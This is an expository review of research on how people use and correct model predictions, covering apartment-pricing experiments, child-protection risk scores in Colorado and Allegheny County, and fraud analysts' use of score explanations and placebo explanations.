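The evidence that a visible formula can make it harder for people to correct a model's mistakes is fairly strong. After seeing this effect in the first experiment, the researchers predicted it would recur in the second, and it did. It also appeared in the fourth, which left out the guessing step, though for that experiment they had registered only that the groups would differ, not which would do better.

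The experiments give stronger evidence that showing people the model makes them miss mistakes than that too many numbers are the reason. If too many numbers were the cause, people who saw eight weights should have missed the error on apartment 12 most often. But in both of the first two experiments, the group with the two-feature formula had the average closest to the wrong price. The researchers could attribute this to that group's higher anchors. People with eight weights also strayed further from the model in general, which may have hidden any loss of attention. The number of features had so little effect on correction that the researchers dropped the longer formula from the fourth experiment, so they never tested whether more weights lead to more missed errors when the anchors are removed.

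Their own pilot study points to another explanation. People priced each apartment before seeing the model's price for it, but after seeing the model price earlier apartments. Those with the short visible formula gave first estimates that were closer to the model's prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the formula's weights and begun to use them. Someone who has learned that a bathroom is worth $350,000 might notice all three bathrooms in apartment 12 and still think $1.5 million a fair price, because they have adopted the model's mistake. The fourth experiment cannot rule this out. Removing the guessing step did not stop people from learning the formula, and a message that calls the layout unusual also gives them a reason to doubt the usual price of a bathroom.

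The poor results with eight weights also have a rival explanation. The longer formula gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to compensate for overlap with the bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants may have thought this was a mistake and trusted the model less. The researchers raise this possibility, but they did not interview participants or record where they looked, which might have shown whether it was correct.

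### Warnings as a remedy

The red message was easy to add and it worked, but under favourable conditions. The researchers already knew which apartments the model had overpriced and showed the message only on those. It named the two features responsible and told people to take them into account. Some participants may have lowered their estimates mainly because the message implied they should. No one saw it on an apartment the model had priced well, so the experiment could not measure whether warnings also lead people to override good predictions.

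In a deployed system, software would have to decide when to warn users. The researchers propose training a second model to detect unusual cases, but that model would also make mistakes. If badly priced apartments are as rare as fraudulent payments, most of its warnings could be about ordinary apartments, and users might learn to ignore the warnings.

Unusual features are only one source of error. Among the test apartments with a known sale price, the two-feature model's largest error in dollars was on an ordinary three-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment, which it priced $560,000 too low. A warning about odd layouts would not have appeared for that apartment. The researchers also suggest asking people for their own estimate first, which fits the third experiment, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks to see them. They had not tested either idea as a remedy.

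### How far the results reach

The participants were lay people paid a flat $1 to $2.50, with no bonus for accurate estimates. A buyer spending her own savings might look harder at a third bathroom, and an estate agent would probably notice it immediately. All four experiments used simple linear models in one neighbourhood, and the evidence on missed errors comes from three apartments that the model mispriced for the same reason. Two of these apartments were made up, so their correct prices are unknown, although the model's price was almost certainly too high for an apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

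Later studies with other tasks give partial support, including the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, though its evidence on error detection was mixed. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. The study's model was off by about 80 bicycles on average, when average demand was 190. About half of the participants saw charts of how each feature affected the model's prediction.

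The charts had no significant effect on whether people chose to use the model or on how accurate they were. This agrees with the apartment results for ordinary cases, although Bohlen and colleagues had far fewer participants and could have missed a small effect. Of the 68 people who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions, so some users can improve on a model they can see and adjust. However, the study's accuracy measure averages over all 20 predictions, so a participant's response to one absurd prediction would barely affect it.

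Visible weights can still help people find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with apartment 12 by looking at how much the formula added for each bathroom and working out what kind of apartment it would overprice. But they had time and were looking for a fault, while their participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

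## Child-protection workers with a score from 1 to 20

Child-protection workers in the United States also judge one case after another with a model's help, but they can draw on much more than the model. Teachers, doctors, police officers and others make about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year. Agencies cannot visit every family, so workers have to decide within minutes which reports to investigate. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, observed teams in a Colorado county that spent five to ten minutes on each report. The teams spent most of that time on the details of the case, then made the decision in a minute or two of discussion. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless, distressing investigation.

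Some agencies give child-protection workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model computes from more than 100 features. In *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021), Alexandra Zytek says workers can find it hard to fit a bare number into how they already work. Yet in one county, children came to less harm when workers could see the score, and in another, workers often went against scores that were wrong.

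### What the screen showed

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes the display that teams used in a Colorado field experiment. When a team member entered a report's number, the screen showed the highest score of any child in the household, 17 in the paper's example, and listed each child's score (16, 15 and 17). A chart also showed the chance that a child with each score would enter foster care within two years, which was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20.

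The chart gave the probabilities that a risk category leaves out. It showed that even a child with the top score was slightly more likely than not to stay at home, but the teams appear to have discussed only the score.

The screen gave no reasons for a score, but workers knew what the model predicted and what information it used, which was mostly the family's past contact with the agency. The model did not use the new report, so a bruise that a teacher had just described did not affect the score. A low score could therefore accompany an alarming report even when the model was working correctly. In some cases, workers had no legal choice about whether to investigate. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no record, and they could not investigate a family with a long record if the new allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect.

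### A randomized trial of the score

The experiment ran from November 2020 to March 2022. When a household first came up, random assignment determined whether the tool would show scores for it, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. The analysis covers 4,681 children and about 170 workers. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in 73% of the cases where it was available.

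Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state. They averaged six kinds of visit into an index: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries and diagnosed maltreatment. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for the other children. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068).

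This is good evidence by the standards of the field, though not overwhelming. Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they combined them. When they counted each relevant visit once, the reduction was only marginally significant (p = 0.100). They found no reliable change in repeat reports or foster placements, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements.

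Teams investigated about 30% of the children with or without the scoring tool. Without it, they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, and the tool barely changed this.

If the teams were neither investigating more families nor following the score, they must have been choosing differently in some other way. To find out how, Grimon and Mills looked at the children the teams did not investigate. Random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of children, so if the uninvestigated children in one group later came to less harm, the teams in that group had probably been better at recognizing who was safe. The harm index of uninvestigated children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, a difference just short of significance at the 5% level. Among investigated children, workers found injuries in about 11% of cases with the score and 6% without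 it, a statistically significant difference.

The cases closest to overrides in the trial are children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate. Without the tool, these children's average harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's mean. With the tool, it was 0.1 above (p = 0.070 for the reduction). Teams that saw the score were about as willing to leave such a child uninvestigated as teams that didn't see it, but they seem to have been better at choosing which children they could safely leave.

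### Why a score might help workers who do not follow it

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score changed what teams paid attention to. A family's history is scattered across many records, and a team with a summary of it can spend more of its few minutes on what is new. The discussion notes give this some support. With the tool, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention other children or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). The reduction in harm was also almost entirely in difficult cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes or discussions of at least 15 minutes.

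Workers also had good reasons to depart from an accurate score. The model predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care, not how much another investigation would help. Within the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit to some of them may have added little. A team that did not visit a child with a score of 20 may therefore have made the right decision even if the prediction was correct, so the trial cannot show how often workers caught the model's errors.

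The exact number may also have hardly mattered, if any score would have reminded teams to think about the family's history. Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out. The act of checking the tool does not explain the benefit, because teams also opened it for control families and wrote "No Score" in their notes. In 11% of the cases assigned to the tool, the score failed to appear. Those children fared about as well as the control group, but this comparison is too small to settle the question.

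The value of the score does seem to have mattered for Black children with below-median scores. In Grimon and Mills's main regression, teams without the tool were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other low-scoring children. With the tool, the gap was 2 points. The whole trial included only 170 Black children, so both figures are very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills estimated whether children would have been safer if the agency had simply investigated the 30% with the highest scores. They assumed, in the score's favor, that skipping the other children whom workers had investigated would have done no harm. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the real teams using the tool still did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the estimate doesn't prove that they outperformed the score. It also gives no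 sign that workers should have followed the score more closely.

### When the displayed score was wrong

In the Colorado trial, nobody knew which scores were faulty. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova had better information about a similar tool in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced this tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. One model predicted whether a child would enter foster care, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool also labeled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

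Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the database sometimes sent the model a zero instead of a feature's real value. The model could therefore score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen up to December 2017. Most were identical or close, but some differed enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

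A "wrong" score here means one that differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. Some scores differed because information about the case, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, had changed in the meantime, not because of the fault. A later version of the paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), has the milder "misestimated" in its subtitle instead of "erroneous".

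| What workers saw | Which reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | All | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Those that should not have had it | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Those with a score that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The rest | About 30% |

Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, which is their error-detection rate for this one kind of error. They overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, so their false-override rate, the share of correct labels they overrode, must have been somewhat below 34%. Workers could tell mistaken labels from correct ones to some extent, but they still investigated most of the families with a mistaken label.

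Workers did better when the score was too low. They investigated a similar share of the reports that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. Later outcomes also supported their judgement. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency provided services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others.

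Scores that were too high made less difference. Except in the highest band, workers investigated these reports about as often as reports correctly given the same score. This may be partly because the errors were harder to spot. When the model received a count of zero despite several earlier reports, the worker could find those reports in the file, but there may be no such obvious evidence that a score is too high.

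Workers who ignored the tool would have produced much the same pattern, because they would have judged every family on its own evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked whether decisions changed when workers got the tool. Workers still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but they investigated more of the high-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones. Among reports whose recalculated score met the mandatory threshold, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The need for a supervisor's approval probably explains some of that increase. Workers as a group evidently paid attention to the tool, though some may have ignored it.

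### The evidence that workers had besides the score

Allegheny's workers heard the allegation, which the score could not fully reflect. They could also look up the family in the county's records, including past contact with the agency and criminal history. Those records still showed the correct child-welfare history when the model received a zero. A worker who saw a low score beside a long list of earlier reports therefore had reason to doubt the score. The workers had also learned to read the records before the tool existed.

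The tool did not show workers the values of any features. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a line reading "previous reports: 0" might have alerted workers to the fault. But they think workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records, in which case they would have missed more children at risk. The apartment experiments make the second possibility plausible, since people who saw the formula there often corrected a bad price less. However, those participants could not check the weights they saw, whereas a child-protection worker can compare the number of previous reports with the file.

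### What workers asked for

Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 child-protection workers in Colorado to learn what they wanted to see alongside the score. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led the development of the scoring model. In a simulated session, three teams discussed real past reports with a score in front of them. One team found a score surprisingly low but did not reconsider its decision, and later said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. Another team looked again at a family's history after seeing an unexpectedly high score.

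The workers wanted to know why the model had given a particular score and how much each feature had contributed. They also wanted to know what changes could reduce a child's risk, but the model could not identify these because it had learned correlations rather than causes. Some wanted to see similar past cases, while others thought they would not have time to read them.

The researchers designed five displays, which they called Sibyl, and tested four of them with 13 of the workers. They gave the workers real reports with the names changed, along with artificial data about the families. The workers made 73 decisions in total, and after each decision they said which displays had helped.

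| Display | What it showed | Share of decisions in which workers found it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific details | How much each feature raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% |
| Factor distributions | What past children with a given score had in common, and how many entered foster care | 20.5% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if features were different | 16.4% |
| Factor importance | Which features mattered most to the model in general | 0% |
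| Similar cases | The histories of past children with similar features | Not tested |

Zytek and colleagues left out the similar cases because workers feared that the display would lead them to judge one family by what had happened to another. The most popular display was a feature attribution computed with SHAP. It originally listed more than 400 features, but after complaints the researchers cut it to the top ten and made the rest available on request.

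These figures record preferences. Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the displays led to better decisions, and because the data were artificial, they had no real outcomes to check decisions against. They told Zewe in 2021 that they planned a quantitative study with real cases. The reason workers gave most often for trusting the model was that its score matched their own intuition, and a display that reassures people who already agree with a score does little to help them notice when it is wrong.

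A few workers used the displays to question the model. One noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a child's risk score, and could not see why that would protect a child. But such doubts can be mistaken. Zytek told Zewe that three earlier reports can lower a child's score if the average child in the data has had more, so a worker might lose trust in a model that is working properly. Zytek and colleagues saw no one use an explanation to correct just one part of the model's reasoning. Workers who disagreed with a score tended to disregard it altogether.

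The researchers also gave the displays to 12 data scientists and social scientists who had never worked in child protection. This group reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of their decisions, compared with 15.6% for the workers. One wrote that they deferred to the model completely in a case because they had no idea what was going on. The groups were small and described their own behaviour, but the difference suggests that knowing the field does more than an explanation to make people willing to disagree with a score.

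### Whether a bare number is enough

Experienced staff seem able to work with an unexplained score if they have their own evidence about a case, a few minutes to consider it and the authority to disagree. Neither study tested whether explanations would help, since Grimon and Mills compared a score with no score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a tool that gave nobody an explanation. If an experiment showed that workers who saw the feature values caught more wrong scores without rejecting more correct ones, there would no longer be a good case for showing the score alone. Such a display might reveal errors like the Allegheny fault.

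Letting people override a model does not by itself improve decisions. Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that people accepted algorithmic recommendations more often when they could adjust them, but that their adjustments made the final decisions worse. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied also did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, even though they too had information about the defendants. Child-protection workers may have done better because their evidence was more useful, or because they decided with colleagues. Grimon and Mills could not compare teams with individuals, and they found no clear difference in harm reduction between larger and smaller teams.

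To catch a mistake, workers also need evidence that the mistake hasn't affected. In Allegheny, the family's records were correct and only the model's copy was wrong. If a clerk had filed an earlier report under the wrong family, the error would have affected both the records and the score, and a worker could have discovered it only from the call or by asking someone who knew the family.

Finally, workers have to keep using their own evidence. Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it saved teams the effort of reconstructing a family's history, but reading that history is probably how Allegheny's workers caught many of the wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who join after a tool is in place will learn to do the same. At the end of the Colorado trial, supervisors still remembered that the score summarized only the family's past, and Grimon and Mills saw no sign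 that teams relied on it too much. But throughout the trial, those teams also had to make decisions about control families without a score, and workers lose that practice once a county shows the score for every family.

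## Fraud analysts reviewing card payments

Fraud analysts typically decide about a card payment in a minute or less, while child-protection teams had at least five minutes for each report. Like those teams, the analysts see far more than the model's score. Two experiments with the same three professional analysts compared their decisions when they saw only a payment's details, when they also saw its score, and when they saw reasons for the score as well. Adding the reasons did not reliably improve their decisions in either experiment. In the second, the reasons slowed the analysts down and made them more confident.

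### How a payment reaches an analyst

Both experiments used payments to a large online retailer, which the researchers do not name. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues describe its review process in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The system neither approves nor rejects payments automatically if they score from 500 to 617 out of 1000, the range where the model is least certain. Analysts review these payments, along with some from outside the range that the retailer's rules send them. Those from outside the range made up 6.2% of the 231,362 payments in the data, which covers September to November 2019.

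About 15% of the payments in the review band are fraudulent. A score in this band is not a recommendation to approve or decline, so analysts neither follow nor override the model, and the error-detection rate does not strictly apply. The nearest equivalents are the share of fraudulent payments that analysts decline and the share of legitimate payments that they decline.

The analyst's screen shows the score, the decision buttons, the billing and delivery addresses, the items, the buyer's browser and device, the location of the IP address, and the history of the card or account. In the experiments, some versions also listed the six features that had most affected the score. Each feature had a description in everyday language and a value, with times converted from seconds to days. Red marked features that had pushed the score towards fraud, and green marked those that had pushed it away. The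 model used 111 features, so the list left out 105 of them for each payment.

In their normal work, analysts can approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who looks into it further and may contact the customer. Escalation usually leads to the right decision, but it takes about ten minutes.

### An experiment in which half the payments were fraudulent

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested what a model's score and an explanation each add to an analyst's decisions. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, and all three analysts were experienced users of the system. The analysts first reviewed payments without the model's help, then payments with a score, and finally payments with a score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which is designed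 for models built from decision trees. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline them.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions | Frauds declined | Good payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
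| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

With the score, the analysts decided 15 seconds faster but less accurately, doing hardly better than a coin toss. The gain in speed was clear (p < 0.01), but the loss of accuracy is less certain (p = 0.08). Jesus and colleagues set their threshold for significance at 0.10, whereas most researchers use 0.05.

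Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, even at the looser level. Amarasinghe and colleagues later mistakenly described it as significant. The researchers had chosen sample sizes to detect differences of about 15 percentage points, but the three methods gained between 5.5 and 8.7 points. The experiment was so small that it couldn't show whether explanations of this kind help a little or not at all.

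The researchers had all three analysts review a small subset of the payments to see how often the analysts agreed. Any two of them made the same decision on about 77% of these payments when they saw only the details, and on 63% when they also saw the score. Since they approved most payments, they would have agreed about that often by chance. With LIME, they agreed on 85%. Jesus and colleagues warn that the subset was too small for these differences to carry much weight.

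The reasons on the screen also depended heavily on the method that produced them. For the same payment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared on average about half of their six features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter, or one or two features. An analyst could therefore see a mostly different explanation of the same score if the company switched methods. LIME's explanations were also repetitive. They used only 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of them. The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly, and they did take longer with it than with TreeInterpreter.

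### Putting a price on wrong decisions

Accuracy is a poor measure of an analyst's work, because declining a good $20 order lowers it as much as approving a $2,000 fraud. For the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues devised a measure called percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that a retailer loses through wrong decisions. They used past payments and the analysts' advice to estimate what each kind of decision is worth.

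| Payment and decision | Worth to the retailer per dollar of the payment | Loss compared with the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Good payment, approved | $4.00 | None |
| Good payment, declined | $3.20 | $0.80 |
| Fraud, declined | $0 | None |
| Fraud, approved | −$3.00 | $3.00 |

The researchers value a good sale at four times its price because they expect the customer to spend another three times that amount over the following years. If an analyst declines a good sale, the researchers assume only a 50% chance that the retailer loses it, since the customer may pay with another card, and a 10% chance that the customer never comes back. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8 times the price. A missed fraud costs more because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder and pays a surcharge. It may also attract more fraudsters and lead to penalties from card processors.

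Write *M* for the total value of the frauds that analysts miss, *D* for the value of the good payments they decline and *G* for the value of all good payments:

percent dollar regret = (3*M* + 0.8*D*) ÷ 4*G*

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. The 85 good payments could bring in 85 × $400 = $34,000. If the analyst misses 8 frauds and declines 10 good payments, 82 of the 100 decisions are correct. The missed frauds cost 8 × $300 = $2,400 and the declined sales cost 10 × $80 = $800, for a total of $3,200. The regret is this total as a share of the $34,000, or 9.4%.

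An analyst who approves everything makes 85 correct decisions but misses all 15 frauds, which cost $4,500, a regret of 13.2%. The less accurate analyst is worth more to the retailer. Declining everything would be worse than either, with 15% accuracy and a regret of 20%.

Given the same costs, declining a payment is the better choice when 3*p* is greater than 0.8(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of fraud. This is true when *p* is above about 21%. An analyst should therefore decline a payment with a 30% chance of fraud, even though it is probably good. Someone judging the analyst by accuracy would usually count this as an error.

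The published formula contains a sign error. The 2022 paper gives the cost of a missed fraud as −3 and adds it to the losses, so every missed fraud would reduce the regret. Amarasinghe and colleagues left this unchanged in the version they presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. With −3, the analyst in the example would have a regret of −4.7%, but all the regrets they report are positive and fit a cost of +3.

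Some of the costs are guesses. The researchers could not tell from the retailer's data how often a declined customer pays another way, so they assumed 50%. They also tried many other combinations of values, with a missed fraud costing one to six times the price and future purchases worth zero to five times the price. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between the screens.

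### The second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues gave the same three analysts payments they had not seen before. This time 15% were fraudulent, as in the real review band, and the analysts could escalate. They reviewed 500 payments with each of seven screens. Two of the screens gave worthless explanations. One listed features chosen at random from those available to the model, and the other listed facts unrelated to fraud.

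The screen with the score alone was important because it allowed the effect of the explanation to be measured separately. An earlier study lacked this comparison. Five anaesthetists judged the risk that patients would run short of oxygen during surgery, either unaided or with both a model's prediction and its explanation. They did better with the model, but nobody could tell whether the explanation had helped.

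| What the analysts saw | Regret | Average time | Correct decisions | Frauds declined | Good payments declined | Frauds among declined payments | Approved | Declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 30.7% | 71.7% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 42.0% | 80.8% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 38.4% | 83.1% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
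| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 37.0% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 43.3% | 85.2% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 42.0% | 85.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 36.5% | 85.8% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

The score raised accuracy by almost 6 points (p = 0.03), although it had lowered accuracy in the first experiment. Nearly all of the gain came from analysts declining fewer good payments. Regret hardly changed, because analysts caught about half of the frauds with or without the score, and missed frauds cost more than declined good payments.

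The score also cut the average time per payment by 28 seconds, mainly because it made the analysts more willing to decide for themselves instead of escalating. Each escalation added a ten-minute penalty to the recorded time, and the analysts escalated 2.2% of payments with the score, compared with 5.9% without it. This difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. Without the penalty, the average would have fallen only from about 44 to 38 seconds.

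None of the three explanation methods significantly changed accuracy, regret or escalation rate compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14, both significant differences. LIME had the highest accuracy of all seven screens and also the highest regret, because its users declined few good payments but missed more than 60% of the frauds.

The share of frauds that analysts declined deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It fell from 49% with the score alone to about 39% with each of the three explanation methods. Each screen had only about 75 frauds, so the drop amounts to seven or eight frauds and could easily be chance. But the share fell with all three methods, and with SHAP and LIME the analysts also declined significantly fewer payments overall. The experiment was too small to show whether such explanations make analysts worse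 at catching fraud, but a larger one might show that they do.

### Explanations with nothing to explain

The two worthless explanations work like placebos in a drug trial, adding something to the screen without useful content. If analysts do better with an explanation, the improvement might come from its content or from having something extra on the screen that makes them look twice.

For the irrelevant version, the researchers listed facts such as the last two digits of the card, the seconds in the payment's timestamp and whether the amount contained a 4. They picked six for each payment and coloured them red or green at random. Analysts could confirm every fact against the payment's details, but the facts had no bearing on fraud.

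The analysts noticed that the placebo explanations were nonsense. They rated the quality of the information much lower on both placebo screens than on the screens with real explanations. They even rated it lower than on the screen with only payment details, although the placebo screens showed the same details plus the score. Yet regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant facts, within the range of the other screens, and accuracy was also similar. Noticing the nonsense did not lead the analysts to escalate more payments either.

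Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the content of the real explanations made little difference. Analysts declined only 30% of frauds when shown irrelevant facts, about 15 fewer frauds than with the score alone, and this is the one figure that does not fit well. A simple comparison of the two shares would be significant at the 5% level, but with so many possible comparisons, one such result may well be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that useless detail can distract even professionals who know it is useless.

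The analysts were also 11 seconds quicker with random features than with SHAP. The escalation penalty explains this better than the researchers' suggestion that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end of the experiment. Without the penalty, the averages are almost the same, about 48 seconds for SHAP and 49 for random features. With random features, the analysts seem to have spent as long on each payment as they had with SHAP but escalated fewer of them.

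*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a more recent placebo experiment that used written explanations instead of lists. People judged how large a model's error was. They were right 47.9% of the time with a text about the case in front of them, 45.8% with a text about a different case, and 45.0% with no text, with no reliable difference between the groups. Texts about the right case increased people's confidence, and texts about the wrong case appeared to increase it by a similar amount. The fraud analysts, by contrast, were less confident with the placebos than with the real explanations. Perhaps a fluent paragraph about the wrong case is harder to recognize as useless than a list that includes the last two digits of a card.

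### Confidence without better decisions

After each payment in the second experiment, the analysts rated their confidence in the decision and the quality of the information from 1 to 5.

| What the analysts saw | Completely sure of the decision (5) | Good information (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 12% | 43% |
| Score | 24% | 54% |
| Score and SHAP | 27% | 64% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% |
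| Score and LIME | 36% | 68% |

The analysts were completely sure of their decisions three times as often with LIME as with the details alone, but they missed more frauds with LIME and the retailer's regret was higher. Confidence was statistically significantly higher with LIME and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. Practice alone does not explain the higher ratings, because confidence fell back to about the score-only level with the placebos, which came last.

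Although the analysts said they were more confident with the real explanations, they escalated slightly more payments than they did with the score alone. The researchers had expected greater confidence to save time by reducing escalations.

The three analysts' opinions of the methods also changed between experiments. LIME was their least popular method in the first and got their highest ratings in the second. The researchers asked different questions in each experiment, and asked about explanations directly only in the first. Even so, a company that chose a method by asking its analysts could have made opposite choices in the two experiments, without learning which method helped them catch more fraud.

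### Why the two experiments disagree

Neither experiment found that explanations made decisions reliably more accurate than the score alone, so the findings differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest when they call theirs drastically different from the earlier ones. The main difference is the effect of the score, which seemed to reduce accuracy in the first experiment and increased it in the second.

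The researchers mention the different fraud rates as one cause. An analyst who approves most payments will be wrong often when half of them are fraudulent and much less often when only 15% are, which explains why accuracy was so low in the first experiment. If the analysts in that experiment had declined the same shares of fraudulent and good payments at a 15% fraud rate, they would have been right about 77% of the time with details only, almost exactly as in the second experiment.

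But the same calculation gives 72% with the score, so the score would still have looked harmful. In the first experiment, the analysts who saw it declined fewer frauds and more good payments, which would not be an improvement at any fraud rate. Either the analysts used the score differently the second time, or one of the results is partly due to chance.

Chance may well explain the difference between the two experiments, since the first result rests on 200 payments per screen and has a p-value of 0.08. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suggest that an unrealistic sample may affect how analysts judge each case. An analyst who expects one payment in seven to be fraudulent but finds that half are may stop trusting her usual sense of what is suspicious. Experience may also have played a part, because by the second experiment the analysts had already reviewed hundreds of test payments with scores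 and explanations. The option to escalate probably mattered less, since they used it for at most 6% of payments.

### Three analysts and a fixed order

The three analysts were the only staff available for this work at Feedzai, so the researchers could not easily recruit more. They assigned payments to screens at random, and their statistical models allowed for differences between the analysts in speed and accuracy. This makes it unlikely that one unusual analyst produced the results. But all 3,500 decisions reflect the habits of the same three people, so the study cannot show how other analysts would behave, or whether beginners gain more from explanations than experts do.

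The order of the screens is a more serious problem for the finding about the score. In both experiments, the analysts saw payment details alone first, then the score, and explanations last. Any effect of practice, boredom or growing familiarity with the sample would therefore look like an effect of the screen. In the second experiment, they approved 72% of payments with the first screen and about 86% with the last two. They may have approved more because of what the later screens showed, or because they gradually realized that most of the payments were good. Varying the order across analysts could have helped separate these possibilities.

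The conditions were also easier than those at work. One analyst said the experiment was less stressful because there were fewer payments to review in the time. At least some analysts checked the values in the explanations against the payment's details. They might not have time to do this on a normal day, so explanations may slow them less in practice. The experiments also gave analysts no feedback on their mistakes. In their regular jobs, they hear about payments they got wrong, which might help them learn which explanations to trust.

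Another limit is that all the payments came from the review band, where scores are middling. The researchers acknowledge that feature attributions may be less useful when the model is unsure.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a follow-up that used simulated users instead of the three analysts. Researchers trained software to detect fraud from the information an analyst would see, with and without the explanations, and the results agreed with those of the second experiment. Chen and Talwalkar stress that such software does not imitate human judgement. The follow-up could test whether the explanations contain information that helps predict fraud, but not whether they help a hurried person find the right line on a crowded screen.

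### What the analysts wanted instead

After the second experiment, the researchers interviewed the analysts, who had used the explanations in three ways. One used them to find parts of the payment worth checking, but only while they made sense. Another stopped using explanations that did not make sense and worked faster that way. The third carefully read and checked each explanation, and expected to work faster after learning to trust them.

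They had several suggestions for a better screen:

- They wanted to be able to check an explanation easily against the rest of the payment's data.
- They wanted to know whether the reasons matched how they or their team usually decide.
- They asked for a record of how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments.
- One wanted all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

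The first suggestion would make a reason easier to test. For the laptop payment in the earlier example, the screen could show "last payment 40 seconds ago" next to the card's recent purchases, where the analyst would see the €15 cable from the same shop. A track record would add information that no feature attribution contains. For instance, the analyst might learn that only 20 of the last 200 payments with a very recent purchase at the top of the list were fraudulent. The request to match the team's usual decisions is riskier, because analysts will find a reason that fits a shared habit reassuring even when the habit is wrong.

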